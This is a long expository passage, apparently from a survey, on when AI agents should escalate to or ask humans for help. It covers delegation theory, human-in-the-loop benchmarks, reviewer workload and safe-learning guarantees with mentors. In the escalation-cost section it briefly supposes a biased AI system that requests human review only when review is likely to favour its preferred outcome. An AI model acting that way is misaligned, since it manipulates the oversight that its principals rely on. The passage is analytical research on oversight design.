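Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question about a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. These rewards imply a threshold much like Chow's. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.55 points in total, so asking raises the expected score if the chance of finding one is above about 15%.

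The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. According to Scale's edition of the paper, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, Ask-F1 on database tasks rose from 18% to 46% after training, and the share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21%, and the share solved from 1% to 7%, a difference of about two tasks out of 30. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other. Precision rose along with recall, so the model had not just learned to ask more often. It is hard to judge from two kinds of task, with 30 tests of each, whether this amounts to a general sense of when to ask, as the researchers believe.

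Ask-F1 also ignores how much harm a missed blocker does compared with an extra question. Suppose one agent asks about 50 of 100 blockers with a precision of 70%, and another asks about 80 with a precision of 40%. The first scores higher, 58% against 53%, but the second misses 30 fewer blockers while asking roughly 130 more questions. The second is therefore the better choice if missing a blocker does more harm than asking roughly four extra questions.

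Every task in HiL-Bench contains something worth asking about, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent would interrupt a person over a task that was already clear. It also tests only whether agents notice missing or conflicting information. Checking for those problems would not catch the false headphones claim, which includes an order number, a price and a plausible story and so gives the system nothing to ask about.

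## What escalation costs and when it is worth it

Chow's rule assumes that each check carries a fixed penalty and that the system hands over every claim on which its confidence is too low. Both assumptions are optimistic. A biased system may request a review only when the review is likely to favor the outcome it is biased toward. An employee who spends ten minutes on each claim can check only 48 in an eight-hour day, however many the system sends her.

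### A cap with a way past it

In the delegation models, a refund system had to pay the cap even if the customer deserved more. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) lets the principal verify what the agent knows, at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule for an agent biased toward higher actions is a "threshold with an escape clause". The agent may choose any action below the threshold. To go higher, it must request verification, and it then gets the action that is right given the facts. The shop's $100 limit, with escalation above it, has the same form.

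The standard refund case, with squared losses and a bias $b$ of 0.2 ($20), illustrates the rule, though the numbers below are not part of the theorem. A review costs $k$ and reveals the right refund θ, which the shop then pays. If $k$ is 0.01, a review costs the shop as much as a $10 error.

With a cap of $m$, the system asks for a review exactly when θ is above $m$. A reviewed refund is always $20 less than the system would like. If the customer deserves less than the cap, the cap falls short of the system's wishes by less than $20 (or not at all), so the system doesn't ask. The shop's expected loss is

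$$L(m)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{m^3}{3}+k(1-m) & \text{if } m\le b\\[2mm] b^2m-\dfrac{2b^3}{3}+k(1-m) & \text{if } m>b\end{cases}$$

Above $20, the loss rises with the cap at a rate of $b^2-k$, so the shop should lower the cap as long as a review adds less to the loss than the bias does. Below $20, the system would exceed the cap on every claim if allowed, so the derivative is $m^2-k$. This gives a best cap of $\sqrt{k}$ and a loss of $k-\tfrac{2}{3}k^{1.5}$. The table shows the results when $k$ is 0.01.

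| Cap | Claims the system escalates | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20% | 0.0287 |
| $50 | 50% | 0.0197 |
| $20 | 80% | 0.0107 |
| $10 | 90% | 0.0093 |
| $0 | 100% | 0.0100 |

The best cap is $10. The system pays $10 to every customer who deserves less than that and sends the other 90% to staff, so it does little more than sort claims. If $k$ rises above about 0.033, the cost of an $18 error, it costs less to use the best cap without any review. The share of claims that staff should review drops from about 82% to zero as $k$ crosses that value.

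The jump occurs because the bias does the same harm on every claim, so if review is worth its cost on one claim, it is worth it on nearly all. Suppose instead that the system is biased toward overpaying by 20% of what each customer deserves. With $k$ still at 0.01, the best cap is $60. The system escalates 40% of claims, and the loss is 0.0060, compared with 0.0068 for the best cap without review. Leaving small claims to the system and reviewing large ones makes most sense when small claims lead to small errors.

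The system in this example is not penalized for requesting a review, but developers might train it not to bother the staff. That training could raise its threshold for escalation without the shop changing any setting. If the system learned to avoid an escalation as strongly as an extra $15 error, it would escalate only when the customer deserved at least $5 more than the cap, and customers who deserved slightly more than the cap would get too little.

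Halac and Yared find that when verification is more expensive, the principal may do better to require it only for intermediate actions, leaving the agent free to choose low or high ones by itself. For refunds, this has the surprising result that the largest go unreviewed.

The refund case shows how this can help. Let $k$ be 0.03, and let the shop permit one large refund, $80, without review. If a customer deserves less than $40, the system prefers a reviewed refund to paying $80, because $80 is too far above its target. If a customer deserves between $40 and $80, it pays $80, which costs the shop 0.0533 per claim on average, instead of 0.03 for a review. On claims that deserve more than $80, paying $80 costs only 0.0133 on average. The shop therefore gains 0.0167 on each claim above $80 and loses 0.0233 on each claim between $40 and $80. It does better than under the threshold rule if the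 group above $80 is more than 1.4 times as large as the group between $40 and $80. With evenly spread claims, the top group is only half as large, so the threshold rule is better.

To use the intermediate rule, the shop must also refuse to correct the largest refunds. A system handling a $95 claim would request a review rather than pay $80. If the shop always paid the right amount after a review, the system would request one for every claim above $80, and it would pay $80 without review only on smaller claims, which would then be overpaid. Halac and Yared prove that the threshold with an escape clause is always optimal if the principal cannot commit to such inefficient outcomes. Most shops probably can't, because a manager who has just learned that a customer is owed $95 would find it hard to insist on $80.

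### How many agents one expert can support

A review mostly takes up somebody's time, and an expert who answers questions isn't doing other work. Luis Garicano published a model of this trade-off in 2000. In his *knowledge hierarchies*, less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to an expert. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job similarly in the 1920s, saying that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions.

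Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version in which each worker spends one unit of time on one problem and can solve a share $z$ of the problems that come up. Each request for help takes $h$ units of the expert's time, whether or not she knows the answer. With $n$ workers, she receives $n(1-z)$ requests and spends $hn(1-z)$ units of time on them. She has one unit, so she can support

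$$n=\frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. If they solve 90% of problems and a request takes half a unit, she can support 20. If they learn to solve 95%, she can support 40. An improvement from 98% to 99% also doubles the number, although customers would hardly notice it. Halving the time per request has the same effect, so a clearer handover file may save as much of her time as a better model.

Helping the workers is a good use of the expert's time only if she knows enough more than they do. Suppose she can solve 99% of problems. Her help raises the number of problems that 20 workers solve from 18 to 19.8, a gain of 1.8. Working alone, she would solve only 0.99. If she could solve only 92%, her help would add 0.4, less than the 0.92 she would solve alone, so she should do her own work instead.

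AI agents change the ratio because they are fast. If the refund system takes 10 seconds per claim, one copy handles 2,880 claims in eight hours. If it escalates one in twenty, that makes 144 escalations, a full day's work for three employees. One employee can therefore support 960 claims a day at that rate, or 2,400 if the system escalates only one in fifty.

Under the formula, the expert is busy every minute, which works only if requests arrive at an even pace. In the simplest queueing model with random arrivals, if an expert needs an average of 10 minutes per case and is busy 80% of the time, cases wait an average of 40 minutes before she starts on them. At 95%, the average wait is more than three hours, so a shop that wants quick answers has to pay for some idle time.

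The model also assumes that workers always know when they can't solve a problem and that a failure produces nothing, rather than causing a loss. But the agents in HiL-Bench often acted on wrong assumptions, and a wrong refund costs money. In this model, a system that fails to ask for help appears to cost little to supervise because it uses less of the expert's time.

### What a ban on autonomy costs

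Ide and Talamàs add AI to the hierarchy in two forms. Autonomous AI can do the work itself as well as advise others, while non-autonomous AI can only advise, like the tools Karnofsky had in mind. They conclude that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, that non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable, and that total output is higher with autonomous AI.

A small example shows where these results come from. The AI can solve 90% of problems, and help still takes half a unit of time. A novice can solve 20% of problems alone, and an expert can solve 99%. The table gives their incomes, measured in solved problems and calculated from the model's formulas. It assumes that each person works alone or with AI, not with other people, and that advice from non-autonomous AI is free because computing power is plentiful.

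| | Alone | With AI that only advises | With autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.80 |

The novice can solve 90% of problems with either kind of AI. But an autonomous agent could earn 0.9 by working alone, so she has to pay 0.36 for its advice. The expert gains nothing from an AI adviser less capable than she is. With autonomous AI, however, she can hire 20 agents for 18, answer their questions, and keep the remaining 1.8 of the 19.8 they produce.

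If the AI may only advise, the expert produces 0.99 by herself instead of the 19.8 her team produces with the agents. The agents could have produced 18 of the missing 18.81 without help. The loss is this large because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and AI agents can do. A shop with 1,000 claims a day has a limited amount of work, so if it bans autonomy, it loses staff time rather than output. At 10 minutes each, approving all 1,000 claims takes 167 hours a day, and reviewing one in twenty takes a little over eight.

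The refund system falls between the two forms, since it does the routine work but needs an employee for the rest. Ide and Talamàs say the same of most current applications, and expect their practical effects to fall in between as well. The nearest case in the paper is "basic" autonomous AI, which can solve about as many problems as the people who did the routine work before. When this AI is introduced, the best experts move to supporting AI agents. The least knowledgeable workers then lose in two ways, because they compete with the AI for routine work and have to take questions to less knowledgeable colleagues than before. When the AI can solve as many problems as the former experts, the least knowledgeable workers gain as well, since they can get good advice cheaply.

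These results concern incomes and output, not safety. If a regulator requires human approval for every action, inequality may well fall, but in this model output also falls, and by more than if approval were required only for exceptions.

### Agents that share one person

An expert with twenty agents also has to decide whose question to answer first, and each agent has to decide whether to ask at all. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that lack a fact they need. In its example, each agent handles one purchase for a manager who hasn't said how long a delivery may take. The agent can ask her or search earlier orders. Asking for a fact is a narrower request than handing over a decision, but both take up the same person's attention.

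Time passes in periods, and the person is available in each with probability $a$. An agent can make one search or do one step of its other work per period. The answer is in the records with probability $p$, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, this chance falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the records never contained the answer.

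An agent that has asked, and has nothing else to do, should keep searching while the person is away as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta+\frac{w}{a}\right)>c$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a search, $η$ is the cost of the person's answer, and $w$ is the cost of each period of delay. A successful search avoids the cost of the person's answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. If $η = w = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the agent should give up after five failures.

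When the agent should ask depends on a further cost, that of interrupting the person. If this cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3, the agent should search once before asking, and if it is 8, it should search three times.

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make an agent ask sooner. Suppose one search settles whether the answer is in the records, there is a 50% chance that it is, an interruption costs 1, and the other costs are as before. The table gives the expected total cost of two plans, calculated from the model.

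| Plan | No other work | One step of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, and ask if that fails | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Ask first, and search if the person is away | 3.30 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search for the answer before asking a person. If it has one other step left, it should ask first, because it can do that step while the person answers, whereas searching would delay the step. In the purchasing example, an agent that still has to compare prices should ask about delivery times right away and compare prices while it waits.

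Asking sooner saves only 0.05, or about 1.4%, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. If her answer cost more than 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would be better. A designer who underestimates the value of the person's time will therefore build agents that ask too soon.

Asking first is better in this case only because the agent can withdraw its question if a search succeeds before the person gets to it. If the agent had to stop searching once it had asked, asking first would cost 4.00, compared with 3.60 for searching first. Being able to withdraw questions can therefore lead agents to ask more of them while lowering the total cost. In a wider set of cases with repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the best achievable cost in every case and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that how rarely an agent asks is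 a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

Several agents also delay each other. A simple system would give each question a score for urgency and send the person the highest, but no score based on one task alone always gives the best order. In the paper's example, the person can answer one question per period:

- Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and a search would find its answer 75% of the time.
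- Task B costs 1 per period, with a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer it.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total of 6.10 instead of 6.14. Once C joins them, she should answer B first, for 7.36 instead of 7.65, even though A and B haven't changed. A will probably be resolved without her, which leaves her free for C in the next period.

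The exact calculation becomes impractical with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. They work out the cost of each task as if it had a person to itself, then add the extra cost of making each pair of tasks share one. If the AI can't find the answer itself in either task and has no other work to do, this extra cost is the smaller delay cost divided by $a$, the fraction of time the person is available. For tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the extra cost is 2, because the less urgent task waits two more periods on average.

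In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this policy cost 0.07% more than the best possible on average, and 1.87% more at worst. It saved 18% to 31% compared with simple rules such as always asking. Most of that saving came from weighing searches against questions at all, because the policy saved only 1.1% compared with one that did this well for each agent but ignored the others. In a separate set of larger simulations, the saving over that second policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The pairwise prices therefore matter much more when someone runs dozens of agents than when they run three.

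Wang and colleagues also tried the policy with agents that were built on a current OpenAI model and chose suppliers for four purchases at a time. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with the one that ignored the other agents. The saving varied a lot among the ten groups tested, with a standard deviation of 27.2%. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the policy saved nothing.

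The agents made no errors in these tests, the simulated person always gave the right answer, and in the model, agents could not act on a guess. The policy also depends on an estimate of the probability that the person is available. When that estimate was too low by 0.2, the policy did worse on average than the one that ignored the other agents, and in one group its cost was about 10% above the lowest possible.

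### Employees who check too little

Each of these calculations assumes that the person paid to review a case actually reviews it. But the employee who receives an escalated claim may pass it to an AI assistant of her own. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, leave it to AI, or leave it to AI and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. The institution sees whether the task succeeded but doesn't choose how she works.

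In one of the paper's illustrations, the worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Suppose that doing the task herself costs her 2. The table shows the results for her three options, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last row is for a worker who is good at finding the AI's errors and chooses how hard to look.

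| How she works | Success rate | Her payoff | The institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Leaves it to AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Leaves it to AI and checks well | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

Before AI, a good checker and a poor checker were equally valuable to their employer. With AI, the good checker and her employer are both better off when she checks its work. The poor checker finds too few errors to justify the effort, so she leaves the task to the AI without checking. The employer's payoff then falls from 6.9 to 4.9, even though the worker is acting rationally and knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

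The change in behaviour can be sudden. A poor checker does the task herself if her cost of doing so is below 1.4, but hands all of it over if the cost is slightly higher. The success rate then drops from 75% to 65%, and an institution that watched only for a gradual decline would get no warning.

Giving her a larger stake can help. If she gained and lost as much as the institution does, even the poor checker would do the task herself. But Huang and colleagues warn that stronger incentives and better AI don't always raise the institution's payoff. Suppose doing the task lowers a poor checker's payoff by only 1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the task herself, and the institution's payoff is 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, she stops doing the task and doesn't check the AI's work, and the institution's payoff falls to 6.2.

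## Guarantees for systems that learn by asking for help

The escalation rules so far are for a system whose knowledge is fixed. But a system that keeps the employee's answers could learn from them and ask less often over time. Whether this is safe depends on whether anyone can repair the mistakes it makes while learning.

### When trial and error fails

Learning theorists usually judge a system by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does than some benchmark, such as the best possible policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation). The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, so the average per case goes to zero. A refund system can reach this goal by trial and error. If it loses $1,000 finding out which claims need a photograph, the loss averages a tenth of a cent per claim over the next million claims.

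This reasoning fails if a single mistake can do permanent damage. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one possible world, action *a* earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action *b* leads to what the paper calls a *trap*, a state that yields no reward forever, whatever the system does next. In the other, the two actions are swapped. A system that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely learn which action is right, because trying the wrong one even once traps it permanently.

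Most guarantees avoid this problem by assumption. Some theorists assume there are no traps, or that somebody resets the system to its starting point after each attempt. Others compare the system only with what it could still achieve from its current position. By that standard, a system in a trap performs perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

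Suppose the shop also sells oxygen machines for use at home, and its system answers customers who report a cracked casing. It can tell them to keep using the machine or to switch it off. If wrong, the first answer could cause a fire and the second could leave a patient without oxygen. The shop can't let the system learn which answer is right by trial and error, but the system could ask a technician.

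### Multiplying the chances

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this kind of learning. In each of $T$ rounds, the system receives an input $x_t$, such as a description of the crack. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a *mentor*, who shows it the action the mentor considers right. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$.

The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The system never sees this number. In real life, too, people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The probability of getting through all the rounds safely is the product of the payoffs, so the regret is

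$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

A product is much stricter than an average, as these four records over 10,000 answers show.

| The system's answers | Average payoff | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 99.9% safe | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| Each is 99.99% safe | 99.99% | 37% |
| One is certain to cause a catastrophe, the rest are perfectly safe | 99.99% | 0% |
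| Each is 99.9999% safe | 99.9999% | 99% |

Sublinear regret is therefore not enough. A system whose total loss equals the square root of the number of cases has an average loss of 1% after 10,000 cases and 0.1% after a million. If those losses are chances of catastrophe, the system is almost certain to have caused one by either point.

Plaut and colleagues instead want the total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows. This is possible even though risks add up over time, because $T$ is the planned length of the run, and the designers can make the system more cautious from the start if they expect it to run longer. Plaut and colleagues also want the share of cases in which the system asks for help to go to zero, because a system that always asked would match the mentor without learning anything.

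### Why the mentor's policy must be simple enough

No system can meet both goals for every possible mentor. Theorem 4.1 states that if the number of questions is sublinear, then in the worst case

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\ \sup_{\mu,\pi^m}\mathbb{E}[R_T]=1$$

A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the system is certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, similar inputs carry similar risks, and the system knows all the inputs in advance.

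To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the range of inputs into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of the two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but becomes slightly dangerous towards the middle. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others, so the system can only guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

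Suppose there are a million inputs, the system may ask 1,000 questions, and there are about 31,600 sections. The system never asks about 97% of the sections and gives roughly 484,000 wrong answers. If the danger grows by one percentage point for every hundredth of the range, the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong answer is about eight in a million, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is 2%. With 100 million inputs, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

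The number of sections must be much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than the number of inputs. If there were too few sections, the system could ask about all of them. If there were as many sections as inputs, each would be so narrow that the danger within it would stay small, and even a system that always answered wrongly would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

The mentor's policy in this proof becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. A technician who tells customers to switch off any machine with a crack over a certain length is much easier to learn from.

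### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm that meets both goals. It starts with a list of candidate policies, such as "switch off above 2 cm" and "switch off above 3 cm", and gives each the same weight. In every round, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
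2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and looks at the action this candidate recommends.
3. It finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that same action. If that case isn't similar enough, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. If the case is similar enough, it takes the recommended action.

The third step requires a similar crack for which the technician gave the same answer as the candidate. If the candidate's answer is "keep using it", a nearly identical crack for which she said "switch it off" doesn't count. This requirement distinguishes the step from an ordinary check for unusual inputs and from a fixed confidence threshold.

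The weights limit how often the system disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity check limits how much harm each disagreement can do. Suppose a single number, such as the length of the crack, describes each case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes over $T$ cases grows as $T^{1/3}$ and the risk from each falls as $T^{-2/3}$, so the total risk falls as $T^{-1/3}$. With a million cases, the system would make 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total risk of 1%. It would ask the mentor about 10% of the time.

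When $n$ numbers describe each case, Theorem 5.2 limits the expected regret to

$$C\cdot\frac{d\,L\,\log T}{\sigma\,T^{1/(2n+1)}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The share of cases in which the system asks falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Here $d$ measures how complicated the class of policies is, $L$ how quickly advice becomes dangerous as cases become less similar, and $\sigma$ how evenly the inputs are spread. The theorem doesn't give the value of $C$, which could easily be large enough to make the bound useless for a million cases. The 1% therefore shows how the risk shrinks but isn't a promise to the shop.

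The number of features matters even more. With 10 features per case instead of one, the same formula implies that the system asks for help in 72% of a million cases. The share would fall to 10% only after $10^{42}$ cases.

### What the guarantee assumes

*Local generalization* means that advice for one case is nearly as good for a similar case:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

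The left side is the difference in risk, in the present case $x$, between following the mentor's advice for $x$ and following her advice for another case $x'$. If $L$ is 1 and the two cases are 0.01 apart, using the advice for $x'$ in case $x$ adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without this assumption, learning can fail even if the mentor's policy is very simple. Suppose the technician gives a different answer only for one narrow range of cracks, and any wrong answer is fatal. A system that asks rarely will probably never ask about that range, but will eventually get a case from it.

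The policy class must also be *learnable*, and the system must know which class it is. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy producing every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "switch off above some length" have a VC dimension of 1. Either answer is possible for a single crack, but no such rule would switch off the machine with the shorter crack and keep the one with the longer crack running.

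This version also requires *smooth* inputs. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, no group of inputs may appear more than ten times as often as it would if all inputs were equally likely. A range that covers 1% of possible crack lengths could then account for at most 10% of the cases. The mix of inputs may change from one round to the next, even in response to the system's actions. KnowNo's guarantee, by contrast, requires new cases to come from the same source as the samples.

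If an opponent may choose each input exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best learner. The crack rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension because the opponent can keep picking a length in the middle of the range still in doubt.

Plaut and colleagues have another algorithm that can handle these rules even then. It divides the range of lengths into small intervals, asks for help the first time a length falls in an interval, and reuses the answer for other lengths there. After using an interval a set number of times, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again. Only the interval that contains the technician's limit can produce wrong answers, and that interval keeps shrinking.

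This algorithm's bound has no hidden constants. For a million cases, with lengths scaled from 0 to 1 and $L$ = 1, the designers can choose settings under which the system asks at most about 158,000 questions and adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the mentor's risk. A shop could use such a guarantee if one measurement determined the right answer.

### When an answer changes the next case

These results compare the system and the mentor on the same inputs, but an answer can affect which inputs come next. A customer who hears that his machine is unsafe may throw it away, and then no technician can inspect it. The shop also wants customers to get useful answers, as well as to avoid disasters.

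*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to this setting. The paper compares the total rewards of the mentor and the system when both start from the same situation and each goes through its own sequence of events. If a wrong first action leads to a trap, the system's regret now includes everything it could have earned afterwards.

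Total regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than $T$, at a rate of roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ (Theorem 10). The system can therefore do almost as well as the mentor on average, while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases and without ever being reset.

The proof relies on the system never observing its payoffs. Because the system behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, a guarantee against catastrophe covers many possible definitions at once. One such definition is drifting into situations that the mentor would have been less likely to reach. If the system's total regret in the catastrophe model is at most $R$ for every such definition, it loses at most $(T+1)R$ in reward over $T$ rounds. With a million rounds, rewards between 0 and 1 per round, and an $R$ of 0.1%, it loses at most about 1,000 out of a possible million.

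The proof also works with other learning algorithms. Designers can take one that performs well when mistakes are harmless, let it learn from randomly chosen questions, and add the similarity check.

Smoothness is a stronger assumption here because the system's own actions help determine the next situation. The assumption usually fails when an action has one exactly predictable result, and the mentor's policy must then meet the stricter Littlestone condition.

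Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires heavy computation, a complete view of the situation and a perfect measure of similarity. It also asks for help very often. With 10 features, the exponent implies questions in 53% of a million cases. The share would fall to 10% only after $10^{22}$ cases, which at 1,000 cases a day would take far longer than the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded cases, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation again. A shop with years of technicians' answers would have such a set.

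### Systems that reason about possible worlds

In earlier work, the system kept a list of theories about the world, updated their probabilities, and used them to decide when to ask for help. This Bayesian approach doesn't need a measure of similarity, but the true theory has to be on the list.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst plausible theory. It ranks its theories by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a level $\beta$. It then chooses the policy

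$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of theories it kept, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if theory $\nu$ is true.

Suppose the agent has three theories about a crack, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Leaving the machine on is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under the three theories, and switching to a spare is worth 0.5 under all of them. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the agent keeps only the first two theories and recommends leaving the machine on, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it keeps all three and recommends switching to the spare.

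To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one theory of the world and one theory of how the mentor behaves. If the mentor's value under those theories exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The agent also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, the designers can set $\beta$ high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to name the event, so this guarantee could cover failures nobody has thought of. The mentor can still cause the event, and once she has, the guarantee no longer protects against a repetition.

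The calculation is intractable in general. The performance result also doesn't establish how long learning takes, and it measures performance from whatever situation the agent has ended up in, so only the safety result offers protection against traps.

Kosoy's system has a numerical limit on its regret. It considers a finite number of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The system draws one hypothesis according to its beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a stretch of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the system takes the action, which is safe because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise,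 it lets the advisor act.

If the system's horizon is roughly $H$ rounds, its total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of times it asks for help grows as $H^{1/4}$. Leaving out constants, that would be 10 requests for a horizon of 10,000 rounds and 100 for a horizon of 100 million. But both constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, they multiply both the regret and the number of requests by at least 1,000.

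Kosoy's guarantee compares the system with the best possible policy, so the system can end up much better than its advisor. A technician who always gives safe advice but often recommends an unnecessary replacement could still teach it to give nearly optimal advice. Plaut's algorithms are guaranteed only to do about as well as the technician, but they allow infinitely many possible situations, whereas Kosoy's proof covers a finite number.

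*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a more recent Bayesian design with several mentors. The agent hands over control when its estimate of the best value it can achieve falls to −1 or below, and it sometimes follows a mentor for a long stretch to learn how well that mentor does. It matches or beats the best mentor it still takes seriously, except at roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, or about 10,000 of the first million.

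### Refusing until certain

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a stricter standard called "knows what it knows" learning. The system may say "I don't know" and then learn the answer, but with high probability every answer it gives must be accurate. The less often it says "I don't know", the better its performance.

For some classes of rules, the system has to refuse very many times. Suppose a technician describes each machine with 20 yes-or-no features, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations is dangerous. An ordinary learner can call every machine safe until it meets the dangerous one, and makes only one mistake. A system that is not allowed to make that mistake has to refuse each new combination until it finds the dangerous one. If the dangerous combination comes last, the system refuses 1,048,575 times.

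Plaut and colleagues need local generalization because of the same difficulty. Their system is allowed some wrong answers because similarity to an earlier case keeps the risk of each one small. If one unusual combination can be deadly while similar ones are harmless, the designers have to accept either a system that asks for help often or a real chance of disaster.

### The mentor in a real shop

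In the theorems, the mentor answers every question before the system has to act. But a technician has other customers, goes home at night and may take 40 minutes to reach a new case. A system that "fails closed" does nothing while it waits, which is safe only if the delay is harmless, and it may not be for a patient whose oxygen machine is failing.

If the system guesses when nobody answers, the guarantee no longer applies. The system asks mainly about unfamiliar cases, where it has no advice on similar cases to limit the danger of a guess. Suppose it asks 100,000 questions, 1% go unanswered, and each guess has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 guesses does so is 63%.

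The number of questions also creates a staffing problem. The system asks the most questions at the start, when it has few earlier answers to compare new cases with, so a shop that hires for the long-run average will have too few technicians early on.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers what a system can do without a mentor, since a capable one may be too expensive. The system can either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or follow a fixed policy that may earn up to 1 but may also cause an unlimited loss. Plaut gives a method with sublinear regret when inputs are drawn independently from one source. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the system has no safe way to find out where acting would help. Doing nothing is also not neutral in the oxygen example.

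The mentor must be competent as well as available, because regret measures only how much worse the system does than she does. If each of her answers is 99.999% safe, she has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million cases without an unsafe answer, so a guarantee that the system will do almost as well provides little safety. She must also choose the actions herself, rather than just approve or reject the system's plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor might never accidentally cause a complicated disaster by her own actions, yet fail to recognize the steps that lead to it when somebody else proposes them.

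The similarity measure may be the hardest part to supply. A system that compares cracks only by length will treat a crack in the lid and an equally long one beside the oxygen outlet as the same case, and will reuse the wrong advice without asking. Fang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar inputs suggest that no single detector will work for every kind of case, though a shop might build an adequate one for a few models of one machine.

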